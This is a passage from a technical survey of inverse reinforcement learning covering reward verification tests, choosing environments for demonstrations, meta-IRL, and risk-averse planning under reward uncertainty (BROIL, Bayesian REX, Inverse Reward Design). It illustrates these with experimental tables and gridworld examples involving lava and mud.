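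When there are no ties, TAC equals twice the accuracy minus one, so a high TAC has the same weakness as high accuracy. The Reacher reward, with 96.6 percent accuracy, would have a TAC of 0.93, even though agents trained on it usually failed. TAC covers only the behaviour included in the ranking.

### A driving test for rewards

A program may be able to find the right questions when they are hard to think of. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare their method to a driving test, with a few questions that any agent must answer correctly. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each question about two trajectories then cuts the space of weights in two, as with the feasible reward set. The program lists all the cuts needed to guarantee good behaviour and discards those that follow from the others. The agent must strictly prefer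 one trajectory to the other in each question, so a constant reward fails.

In a gridworld with a goal, white squares and water, two questions were enough to verify any reward of this form. For a known list of environments, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the requirements of each. If goal and lava are the only features in layouts A and D, two questions cover the usual start in both: whether reaching the goal is better than wandering forever, and whether the eight-step detour in D is better than crossing the lava. A lava penalty of 2 fails the second question, and finding this out doesn't require training an agent.

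Brown and colleagues also tested the approach when nobody could write down the true reward. In a driving simulator, they built tests from a simulated person's preferences, and one six-question test classified every reward correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72 percent accuracy.

One theorem shows that two specially built environments can be enough to verify an agent's approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. The tester must know the true reward, design both test environments freely and see the agent's entire policy in each. The other environments can have different actions and transition laws but must have the same states. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a new game level, which has new states.

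### With ten demonstrations and no true reward

Someone with ten demonstrations from ten levels can fit the reward to nine, test it in the tenth, and repeat this for every level. Each test should compare the reward for the demonstration with the reward for three other trajectories that begin in the same state, for example standing still, a behavioral clone with random actions mixed in, and a shortcut through something harmful. These should run until the episode ends, because cutting them to the same length would hide a bonus for surviving. If the reward came from adversarial training, a discriminator loss that quickly fell to zero is a reason to doubt the reward even before testing it.

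Four trajectories per level make six pairs, or 60 across ten levels, which one person can rank in an afternoon. Any pair that the learned reward misranks is worth investigating, but a perfect result is only weak evidence that the reward is correct. If the pairs were independent, a reward as accurate as the one in Reacher would rank all 60 correctly about one time in eight.

If the levels can be edited, the next step is to move the goal, change its colour or remove it, and then score the old route and the correct new one, as in layout C. It also takes little effort to fit several reward models to different subsets of the demonstrations. Measuring EPIC or DARD distances between these models in levels without demonstrations shows where they disagree, and those levels are worth checking more closely.

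The last check is to train an agent on the learned reward in new levels and watch what it does. Without a true reward, the agent's performance can't be scored, but a person can compare the episodes with the highest learned reward to a demonstration, or judge them by common sense, and add them to the ranking. This check takes the most resources, but it can reveal mistakes that nobody would have thought to test for, such as the spinning arm in Reacher.

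## In which environments should an expert demonstrate?

Levels where the best route depends on which candidate reward is used are worth checking. They are also good places to ask for the next demonstration, because the route the expert takes can rule out several candidates at once. If the same route is best under every candidate, a demonstration reveals little about which one is right.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) illustrates why the choice of environment matters with a maze that contains three goals and some strips of lava. Each goal is worth 1 and each lava square −1. Because future rewards are discounted (γ = 0.9), the expert heads for the nearest goal, which in a fixed maze is always the one in the top right corner. However many demonstrations the expert gives in that maze, a reward for that corner alone fits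 them as well as a reward for all three goals. But if a wall blocks the way to the corner, the expert has to go to another goal, and a single demonstration reveals that this goal is rewarded too.

The learner in this experiment could add, remove or move walls, but not goals or lava. It chose three mazes and received two demonstrations in each, which was enough to find all three goals and most of the lava. Six demonstrations in the original maze revealed only one goal. Demonstrations in mazes with randomly placed walls also failed to reveal all three, partly because some of these mazes shut the expert in. Some goals stayed hidden even with eight random mazes that left the expert a way out. These are individual runs, so they illustrate the idea well but don't show how often it works.

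### Where would the best guess do worst?

The learner keeps a probability distribution P(R) over rewards, as in Bayesian IRL. For an environment T and a policy π, the *Bayesian regret* is the regret the learner expects, given its uncertainty about the reward:

BR(T, π) = Σ P(R) × [V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)], summing over candidate rewards R

V* is the best possible return in T under R, and V is the return of π. The learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where even the best policy has a high expected regret:

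next T = arg max over T of [min over π of BR(T, π)]

Kleine Buening and colleagues call this the maximin environment. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the current distribution.
2. In each available environment, find the policy with the lowest expected regret. This is the optimal policy for the average of the sampled rewards.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest regret is highest.
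4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a learner considers lava penalties of 2 and 10 equally likely. In layouts A, B and C, both penalties lead to the same route, so the lowest expected regret is 0. In layout D they don't:

| Route in layout D | Return if the penalty is 2 | Return if the penalty is 10 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the lava | 4.78 | 4.78 | 0.35 |
| Through the lava | 5.49 | −1.71 | 3.25 |

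Going around the lava is the better choice, but it still has an expected regret of 0.35, so the learner asks for a demonstration in D. If a perfect expert goes around the lava, the learner can rule out the penalty of 2, and if the expert goes through it, the learner can rule out the penalty of 10.

If the candidates were 10 and 1,000 instead, the learner would be very unsure how bad lava is, but the best route would be the same in all four layouts. The expected regret would be 0, so the learner wouldn't use a demonstration to find out how bad lava is, though a rule that only reduces uncertainty might.

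If the maximin regret is zero, the average reward is guaranteed to lead to an optimal policy in every available environment. An average of losses can be zero only if every loss is zero, so the policy must be optimal for every candidate reward, including the true one.

This assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and it doesn't cover environments outside the set. Under the Boltzmann model of the expert, no demonstration reduces a reward's probability to exactly zero, so demonstrations can bring the regret close to 0 but not to 0. The regret computed from a finite sample of rewards can be 0, but only because the sample leaves out some candidates, possibly including the true one. A small regret is still informative. If the expected regret in an environment is 0.01, then by the learner's own probabilities, the chance of losing more than 0.1 there is at most 10 percent.

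### Bayesian and adversarial versions

The Bayesian version, ED-BIRL, differs only slightly from ordinary Bayesian IRL. It still multiplies the likelihoods of the demonstrations, but it computes each likelihood with the Q-values of the environment that demonstration came from. Sampling rewards this way is slow, so Kleine Buening and colleagues use it only for small problems.

ED-AIRL is designed for larger environments. AIRL produces a single reward instead of a distribution, so ED-AIRL runs it separately on the demonstrations from each environment and treats the resulting rewards as equally likely. It also fits one joint reward to all the demonstrations. Each environment has its own agent and shaping term h, but all of them share the reward g. The next demonstration comes from the environment where an agent trained on the joint reward loses the most, as measured by the separate rewards.

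A handful of separate rewards only crudely approximates a distribution. The rewards may disagree because AIRL's training is erratic, as the paper acknowledges, rather than because the demonstrations leave the reward uncertain.

### Chosen environments against random ones

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested ED-AIRL on a continuous maze with three targets to collect in any order, and on four simulated robots with altered bodies and gravity. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. Every method received 50 expert trajectories, either all from the standard environment or spread over five environments (ten for the maze). The researchers then trained new agents on each learned reward in the test environments. For GAIL, cloning and RIME (a method that learns one policy from several environments), they tested the learned policies directly.

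These are the average scores in the test environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| RIME, random environments | −52 | 53 | −10 | −4 | −45 |
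| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 75 |
| Cloning, one environment | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

(The paper's summary table gives −6 for cloning in Hopper, which looks like a copying error. The figure here is from its detailed results.)

On the first four tasks, AIRL did better with demonstrations from several environments than from one, but choosing the environments carefully helped only in the maze and Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did slightly better, by less than the margin of error. The maze comparison also favours ED-AIRL, because the agent couldn't move in one of the 20 environments. ED-AIRL avoided that environment in all five runs, while random selection could include it. A person choosing by hand would have avoided it too, but the paper doesn't compare ED-AIRL with hand-picked environments.

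The maze experiment also tested a single environment, where the expert always collected the right-hand target first, then the middle one, then the left. AIRL learned a reward for collecting them in that order, which penalised the agent for taking the other two if the right-hand one was blocked. More demonstrations in the same environment didn't help much. With chosen environments, performance in the 20 demonstration mazes rose until 25 trajectories and then levelled off at about 65 percent of the expert's.

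The results in the last two columns are reasons not to learn a reward by default. Cloned policies transferred almost perfectly in Swimmer, and every AIRL reward on Ant produced agents that performed worse than random. AIRL is known to fail on the standard Ant, and Fu and colleagues used a modified version.

RIME's poor scores may be due to how different these environments are from one another. It did much better in tests by Villin and colleagues, who also compared ED-BIRL's selection rule with one of their own. Their rule estimates how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly. It then picks the environment that would add the most information to what the learner already has. These are the worst losses under new laws, from their experiment with ten training laws and 100 demonstrations:

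| How the learner picked the laws | Ten equally different laws | Some similar laws, some unusual |
|---|---|---|
| By information | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| By Bayesian regret | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One law throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments' laws all differ from each other equally, demonstrating in each environment in turn works almost as well as choosing where to demonstrate. Choosing works better when some environments are nearly identical, because taking turns wastes demonstrations on the duplicates. In a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen for the information they provide did as well as 100 demonstrations, one in each maze.

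Villin and colleagues prove a matching result in which the loss depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. The proof applies to a version that first takes turns for a while to get a reliable estimate of the reward. The version in the table skips this step and did slightly better without it.

In both papers' small mazes, the walls move but the goals stay fixed, and the learner estimates a separate reward for each square. Such a reward can carry over to new walls but not to a moved goal, as in layout C. These results therefore apply more to new transition laws than to new levels.

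### When the teacher knows the reward

Larian and colleagues let the goals and lava move as well, because their reward is a weighted sum of features. They also reverse the problem by having a teacher who knows the true reward look for the smallest set of lessons that conveys it. Their algorithm is Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT).

HSCOT lists all the constraints on the reward weights that any feedback in any training environment could provide. It then works in two stages:

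1. **Environments.** Pick the environment that can provide the most constraints. Then pick the one that adds the most new ones, and continue until the chosen environments can provide every constraint on the list.
2. **Feedback.** Within those environments, pick demonstrations or other feedback in the same greedy way until every constraint is covered.

For example, a teacher who demonstrates in layout D doesn't need layout A, because D sets a higher minimum for the lava penalty. But HSCOT, as the paper describes it, removes only exact duplicates from the list, so it would still cover A's constraint and may use more environments than necessary. The driving test by Brown and colleagues avoids this problem.

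Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 six-by-six gridworlds and 50 lava mazes, each set with a single true reward. They kept ten of each for testing and repeated everything ten times with newly generated environments. The comparison method, uniform teaching, picked the same amount of feedback at random across the training environments. The average numbers of environments used were:

| Feedback | Gridworlds, HSCOT | Gridworlds, uniform | Lava mazes, HSCOT | Lava mazes, uniform |
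|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

With HSCOT, regret in the held-out gridworlds was zero for every type of feedback, and in the held-out lava mazes it was close to zero. With uniform teaching, regret was clearly above zero in both. In the paper's map of one set of 50 lava mazes, average regret was zero for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, but 0.188 for emergency stops.

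Uniform teaching did worse even though it used more environments, and it covered only a small fraction of the constraints, so spreading feedback widely isn't enough. However, the two methods differ in how they choose both feedback and environments, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each choice contributed. Testing carefully chosen feedback in random environments would have helped separate the two effects.

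The larger limitation is that the teacher has to know the true reward and the transition laws of all the training environments. A teacher who can write down the reward could give it directly to the agent. HSCOT is more useful as evidence of how little teaching could be enough, and its use of demonstrations in only about five layouts is encouraging. But the lava mazes have only four features, the learner knows all of them, and the feedback contains no mistakes. A learner that has to discover its features from images would probably need more teaching.

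### Waiting for mistakes

An earlier paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), also studies how to learn one reward from many tasks. It separates the reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as parking the car, and a hidden part that stays the same across tasks, such as consideration for other drivers. It proves that an agent that can design its own tasks needs few demonstrations.

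The proof uses a binary search. In every state, the expert can either stay forever or move to a reference state worth 0. Suppose the hidden reward for each state is between −1 and 1. If the agent adds a known bonus of 0.5 for staying in a state and the expert leaves anyway, the hidden reward there is at most −0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven are enough to estimate all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are.

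Each of these demonstrations must show what the expert does from every state, whereas an ordinary recording starts from only one. The agent must also be able to construct any task.

Amin and colleagues also studied the opposite case, where the agent has no say in the tasks. The agent acts on its best guess, and a person demonstrates only when the agent's policy loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the reward weights still possible and acts on the weights at its centre. Each mistake cuts the ellipsoid through the centre, and the agent fits a new, smaller one around the half that remains. The total number of mistakes is at most

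2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. With two weights and ε = 0.1, that is 48 mistakes. They also proved that when someone else picks the tasks, the worst case must grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε), so no algorithm can match the binary search.

This is closer to how people correct a robot they already own, but the mistakes happen in real use. The limit also covers only the number of mistakes, not when they occur, so an agent with a lava penalty of 2 could work perfectly for years before encountering a layout like D.

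He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, look for such layouts before the agent is deployed. In their setting, a designer writes a reward, tests it in a few environments and revises it when it fails. Their method assumes only that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environments the designer has considered. From this it infers a distribution over possible true rewards, then proposes the environment that should reveal the most about the true one. The designer revises the reward to work there too, and the process repeats.

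They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six features. With simulated designers, the proposed scenes led to better rewards than either random scenes or the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes tended to repeat problems that the designer had already fixed. One of the most useful proposals was a road with only two other vehicles, one of which the car hit. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then tried the method for four rounds each. Their final rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the method had picked the scenes.

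Writing a new reward takes more expertise than giving a demonstration, and it is a different kind of feedback. But the same search could help experts choose where to demonstrate. Like the other methods, it requires a simulator and a set of environments similar to those the agent will face.

### What does it cost?

Choosing by regret takes a lot of computation. The number of policies Kleine Buening and colleagues have to train grows with the square of the number of rounds, and five rounds on a simulated robot took between half a day and a full day on one machine. An expert may not want to wait for this between demonstrations. The rule by Villin and colleagues takes less computation because it reuses policies that IRL has already trained. They also describe a variant that picks all the environments before any demonstrations, so the expert could give them all in one session.

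The effort needed to build the environments varies even more. A game generator produces levels automatically. In a kitchen, someone can easily move a cup or put a chair in the way, but not change the walls. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest building a few new environments each round and choosing among those, though the method can then detect only the uncertainty about the reward that those few would reveal.

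An easier option is to keep one environment and choose where the expert starts. Bajgar and colleagues pick the starting states where a demonstration should reveal the most about the learner's regret, and they prove that the resulting policy is probably close to optimal even if the expert is noisy. This helps when the expert rarely visits some parts of the environment, but it can't resolve an ambiguity that exists throughout the environment.

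An algorithm that searches for informative levels may also pick strange ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider unsolvable mazes useless, but the information rule often chose them. In the model that Villin and colleagues use, an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, and the learner can infer from this that all the reachable squares are equally good. A real person would more likely stop and ask what was wrong. The learner would then interpret their behaviour with a model that doesn't fit it, so it seems safer to exclude levels that the expert can't finish.

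The best evidence from people comes from comparisons. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to choose which pairs of robot trajectories to show someone. It samples several possible rewards and plans the best trajectory for each, then searches for an environment where comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative. In one task, a robot carries coffee across a table, and *CRED* rearranges the objects on it.

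In their study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. These are the median correlations between the learned and the intended reward:

| Method | Coffee across a table | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The differences between CRED and the other methods were all statistically significant, except the one from random trajectories in the coffee task. Participants also rated CRED's questions easier to answer, with a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other methods. So an environment can be informative for the algorithm without confusing people.

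Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study doesn't test whether the method can discover people's own preferences. Demonstrating is also harder than choosing between two finished trajectories, especially in an unfamiliar layout. In all the experiments described here where rewards were learned from demonstrations in chosen environments, the expert was a program.

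## What can prior tasks and explicit uncertainty add?

When no more demonstrations are available in any layout, related tasks can help by showing which rewards are plausible before the new task begins. If several rewards still fit the demonstrations, an agent can keep all of them and look for behaviour that is acceptable under each.

### Learning from earlier tasks

*Meta-IRL* uses demonstrations of many earlier tasks to make the reward of a new one easier to infer. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by learning a good starting point for the reward network. They measure how badly a reward fits some demonstrations with the maximum-entropy loss L, which is lower when the reward makes those demonstrations more probable. Training repeats four steps:

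1. Pick an earlier task and split its demonstrations into two groups.
2. Start from the shared weights θ and adjust them to fit the first group: φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), where α is the step size.
3. Measure how badly the adjusted reward fits the second group, L₂(φ).
4. Change θ in the direction that lowers L₂(φ).

The shared weights θ should be a few small steps away from a good reward for each task, but they don't have to be a good reward for any task themselves. For a new task, the learner starts at θ and takes up to 20 steps on the new demonstrations. Since it stays close to θ, this works roughly like Bayesian IRL with a prior centred at θ.

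In the first test, the reward network received a picture of a map with three objects: one goal and two obstacles. The demonstrations came from one layout, and the test placed the same objects elsewhere. With fewer than ten demonstrations, the meta-learned reward transferred much better than one learned from scratch, even for objects that weren't in any earlier task. With 20 or more demonstrations, learning from scratch worked just as well.

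The second test took place in simulated houses, with 1,004 earlier tasks and five demonstrations of each new one. These are the success rates for going to a place and for the harder task of fetching an object and taking it somewhere:

| Method | Go, known houses | Fetch, known houses | Go, new houses | Fetch, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 8% | 0.4% | 12% | 4% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 88% | 42% | 90% | 48% |
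| Ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuning | 84% | 37% | 90% | 38% |
| Meta-learned reward, before the demonstrations | 35% | 6% | 35% | 4% |
| Meta-learned reward, after the demonstrations | 91% | 52% | 91% | 56% |

Xu and colleagues computed the best policy for each learned reward, so the failures come from the rewards themselves, except in the case of behavioral cloning. Using earlier tasks helped with fetching, but ordinary pretraining on the same tasks gave worse results than starting from scratch. Pretraining fits one reward to all the tasks on average, which can be a bad starting point for any particular task.

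The house results are weaker evidence about new layouts than the map results. A house counted as "new" if no earlier task had used it, but the five demonstrations apparently came from the same house as the test. The reward network also received images with every object already labelled.

### One demonstration and a hidden task variable

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) infer the reward for a new task from only one demonstration. They describe each task by a hidden variable m, a few numbers that might encode where the goal is. One network infers m from a demonstration, and another, shared by all tasks, computes the reward f(s, a, m). For a new task, the learner infers a new m and keeps the reward network unchanged.

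They train both networks with a version of AIRL. AIRL alone could learn an average reward for all the tasks without using m, so they add a term that makes m recoverable from the agent's behaviour. The demonstrations don't need task labels.

To test the rewards, Yu and colleagues showed the learner one demonstration of an unseen task and then changed the environment. In a maze they moved a barrier to the other side, and on the simulated ant they disabled two legs:

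| Method | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| New agent trained on the learned reward | −9.0 | 153 |
| Policy learned alongside that reward | −28.9 | −47 |
| New agent trained on an ordinary AIRL reward | −29.1 | −76 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |

In the original maze, a policy that imitated a single demonstration scored −6.7, slightly better than the policy learned with the reward, which scored −7.4. The reward therefore helped only when the environment changed and an agent could practise there. The comparison with AIRL is less informative because a single AIRL reward had to cover every task.

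### When the earlier tasks are the wrong ones

Both methods assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. In the map experiment, every expert had a penalty of 1 for a step on dirt, 2 for grass and 8 for an obstacle, so they all preferred dirt even though the objects changed from task to task. If a new task made grass better than dirt, a few gradient steps from θ might not be enough to reverse that preference, and Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

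The hidden variable, m, has a similar limit. The maze tasks differed only in where the goal was, so m did not have to encode anything else. If someone then demonstrated a detour around mud, the network would probably ignore the detour or treat it as evidence about the goal. Yu and colleagues also assume that all the earlier tasks share a transition law. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more general problem in which that law can vary too.

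The total number of demonstrations is also larger than it looks, because someone had to demonstrate a thousand other errands before the five demonstrations of the new one.

### Two rewards that disagree about mud

Suppose layout E is layout A with mud in the centre instead of lava. No demonstration included mud. In nine out of ten earlier tasks mud was harmless, and in the tenth it carried a penalty of 10, so the learner assigns these two rewards probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Demonstrations in layouts A to D can't change those probabilities, because both rewards predict the same behaviour there.

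| Route in layout E | Return if mud is harmless | Return if mud costs 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | 7.29 | −1.71 | 6.39 |
| Around the mud | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 |

An agent that maximises average reward walks through the mud. A cautious agent goes around it, which lowers its average reward by 0.49 but avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing 7.61.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make the amount of caution adjustable. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

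λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

CVaR, the *conditional value at risk*, is the average return under the worst few percent of the candidate rewards, weighted by probability. With λ = 1 the agent considers only the average return over all the candidates, and with λ = 0 only the worst cases.

In layout E, the worst 5 percent is entirely the reward in which mud carries a penalty of 10, so going through the mud scores 6.39λ − 1.71(1 − λ). Going around scores 5.90 whatever λ is. The agent goes through the mud only if λ is above 0.94.

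### Sampling a hundred thousand rewards

A real task has far more than two candidate rewards. Standard Bayesian IRL has to compute how an expert would behave under each one, which for an Atari game takes more than ten hours of training per candidate. Brown and colleagues designed Bayesian REX, the Bayesian version of T-REX, to avoid this computation.

They first train a network that turns each screen into 64 numbers, using the ranking and several other tasks, such as predicting the next screen. They then freeze the network and write the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the total reward of each recording, which is

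R = w · Φ

Φ is the sum of the 64 numbers over the whole recording, so the computer calculates it once. A random search then makes small changes to the weights w and tends to keep weights that explain the ranking well. With twelve ranked recordings, 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

The speed doesn't make up for having very few recordings. In small gridworlds, two ranked recordings, which give only one comparison, led to an average loss of 1.78, compared with 0.04 for standard Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations.

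Once the samples exist, anyone can check a policy by computing its return under every sampled reward. The 5th percentile is the return that it exceeds under 95 percent of them:

| Game and policy | True score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, never acts | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Seaquest, partly trained agent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
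| Seaquest, never acts | 0 | 2,472 | 843 |
| Breakout, partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |
| Breakout, never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile across the sampled reward functions gives a low rating to the idle policy that the average favoured. In Seaquest it doesn't, because nearly all the sampled functions reward staying alive. In Breakout it gives the best player the lowest rating. The best of the twelve recordings scored only 32, so none showed whether hitting the higher bricks was good.

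Ranking more recordings corrected both mistakes. In Seaquest, ranking one recording of the idle policy lowered that policy's 5th percentile to −578. In Breakout, ranking one recording of the idle policy and one of the good player raised the good player's 5th percentile to 289.

### Ensembles

A simpler way to get several rewards is to train several networks on different samples of the data. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five T-REX networks on the same recordings. Agents trained on the ensemble's reward did slightly better than those trained on Bayesian REX's average reward in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, but worse in Breakout (254 points against 391), Enduro (281 against 488) and Seaquest (0 against 735).

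The ensemble was better at detecting the idle policy, giving it a lower 5th percentile than any of four partly trained agents in all five games. But it also made skilled policies look risky. In Beam Rider, a cautious agent using this ensemble would have preferred a policy that scored 454 to one that scored 5,737, because their 5th percentiles were −120 and −2,295, respectively.

Researchers have since applied pessimistic ensembles to language models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several models on preferences and derives a reward from each. A response's reward is higher the more likely the model is to produce it relative to a reference model. The policy then maximises the lowest of these rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is the same kind of caution as in layout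 E, but the data are comparisons of text, so the paper offers at most indirect evidence about demonstrations and new levels.

### Training an agent to be cautious

BROIL solves its problem exactly, which requires a known transition law and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to continuous tasks with a method called PG-BROIL. The method scores each batch of practice episodes under every sampled reward, finds the rewards under which the agent currently does worst, and gives them extra weight in the next update. In layout E with λ = 0.5, the reward with a mud penalty of 10 has a probability of 10 percent, but it would count for 55 percent of the update as long as the agent kept crossing the mud.

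One of their tests is close to the mud example. The learner received five comparisons of recordings in which a robot arm reached for a target and never entered a marked region. Javed and colleagues then trained and tested agents in new layouts, where the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The sampled rewards agreed that the target was good, but their weights for the region ranged from −1 to +1. These are averages per 200-step episode:

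| Method | Steps in the region | Steps on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average of the sampled rewards | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The average reward happened to give the region a small bonus, so agents trained on that reward entered it. The cautious agents mostly stayed out and spent at least as much time on the target. Each method had only three training runs, and the results varied a lot between episodes, so the difference in time on the target may be due to chance.

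Caution can even make an agent do more. In another task, a robot had to pick up rubbish in a white area and stay out of a grey border, and the learner had three comparisons to learn from. The average of the sampled rewards gave about as much for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, and agents trained on it collected 1.6 pieces per episode. Under many of the individual samples, however, being in the white area was bad. A cautious agent couldn't rely on being rewarded for staying there, so it collected more rubbish, at 8.4 pieces per episode.

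Javed and colleagues report that result only for the best value of λ, 0.8. Finding the best value requires the true reward, or at least someone to watch the agents and choose. Setting λ close to 0 also made training unstable. In one navigation task, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 both on average and in the bad cases.

### Trusting a written reward only where it was tested

The same caution can apply to a reward that a person wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers check a reward in the environments they have in mind. A written reward is then good evidence about which behaviour is right in those environments, and weak evidence about anything else. For true weights w and written weights w̃, the formula is

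P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

φ̃ is the average total of each feature when an agent follows the written reward in the designer's environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) accounts for how well other written rewards would have done there.

If that environment has no mud, the total for mud is zero whatever the agent does, so the weight for mud drops out of both w · φ̃ and Z(w). The learner's belief about that weight therefore doesn't change, even if the designer gave mud a weight of 0. One of the paper's approximations treats the behaviour produced by the written reward as a set of demonstrations and runs ordinary IRL on them. He and Dragan later used this kind of inference to search for road scenes that would reveal a designer's mistakes.

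Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave agents rewards written for maps of dirt and grass, then tested them on maps where 5 percent of the squares were lava. An agent that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while a more cautious one, which sampled possible rewards and planned for the worst of them, mostly avoided it. This worked even when the agent had no lava detector, only 50 raw numbers per square. Both agents did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal agent. The cautious agent had a harder inference to make, because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned with the classifier's labels.

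### Bad compared with what?

Planning for the worst case has a technical trap. Suppose an agent can choose X or Y and has two candidate rewards:

| | X | Y | Worst case favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 3 | 0 | |
| Reward 2 | −1 | 0 | Y |
| Reward 2 with 5 added to both options | 4 | 5 | X |

Adding 5 to the second reward's values for both options doesn't change which one it prefers, but it reverses the cautious choice. Demonstrations often can't determine such constants, so the agent needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results by measuring each reward against the average behaviour in the training environment. They think this worked because their test maps were similar to the training maps. Using the starting state as the reference makes a very uncertain agent stay where it is.

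Brown, Niekum and Petrik found the same issue in a gridworld of white and red squares, where a single demonstration stayed on white. With λ = 0, BROIL's policy still took a shortcut through a red square, because some plausible rewards also penalized white squares, and under those rewards a long detour was the worst outcome. When they measured each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red completely. The demonstrator had also crossed white squares, so the penalty for white mattered less in the comparison and red became the main risk.

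### When caution means doing nothing

In layout F, mud fills the whole middle column, so the agent can't go around it. Crossing returns 7.29 or −1.71, as before, and staying put returns 0. With λ = 0 the agent never moves, although the mud is probably harmless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

A moderate λ helps here. The agent crosses the mud in layout F if λ is above 0.21, so an agent with λ = 0.5 crosses the mud only when it can't go around it. But the right value depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which demonstrations don't show. A vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar carpet can reasonably take more risks than a car that meets an unfamiliar object.

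Caution also makes an agent avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the goal of such planning as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the candidate rewards, and by that standard gold and lava look equally bad. Asking a person is often better than staying away, since one competent demonstration in layout E would show which of the two rewards is right.

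### When every candidate is wrong

All these methods assume that at least one candidate reward is close to the true one. If the frozen network in Bayesian REX has no feature that separates mud from ordinary floor, all 100,000 sampled rewards give the two the same value. Mud then scores no worse than floor even under the worst 5 percent of the samples, so even the most cautious agent has no reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar example, in which the learner sees each type of terrain only as red, green and blue values. There may be no weighted sum of these values that ranks the terrains correctly.

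Ensembles have the same weakness. If all five networks have learned to reward going right instead of reaching the coin, taking the lowest of their scores doesn't help. The probabilities don't reveal this error either, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. A bad fit to held-out demonstrations can reveal that something is missing, but not if the missing feature is a terrain that none of the demonstrations contain.

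## Do pretrained reward models generalise from few demonstrations?

Demonstrations that contain no mud can't show whether mud is bad, however many there are, but a model pretrained on large amounts of text and video may already have learned something about it. Meta-IRL gets such background knowledge from demonstrations of similar tasks, while a pretrained model gets it from data mostly unrelated to the task. Researchers now use pretrained models to score a robot's behaviour, to infer what a demonstration was meant to achieve, and to control robots directly without a reward.

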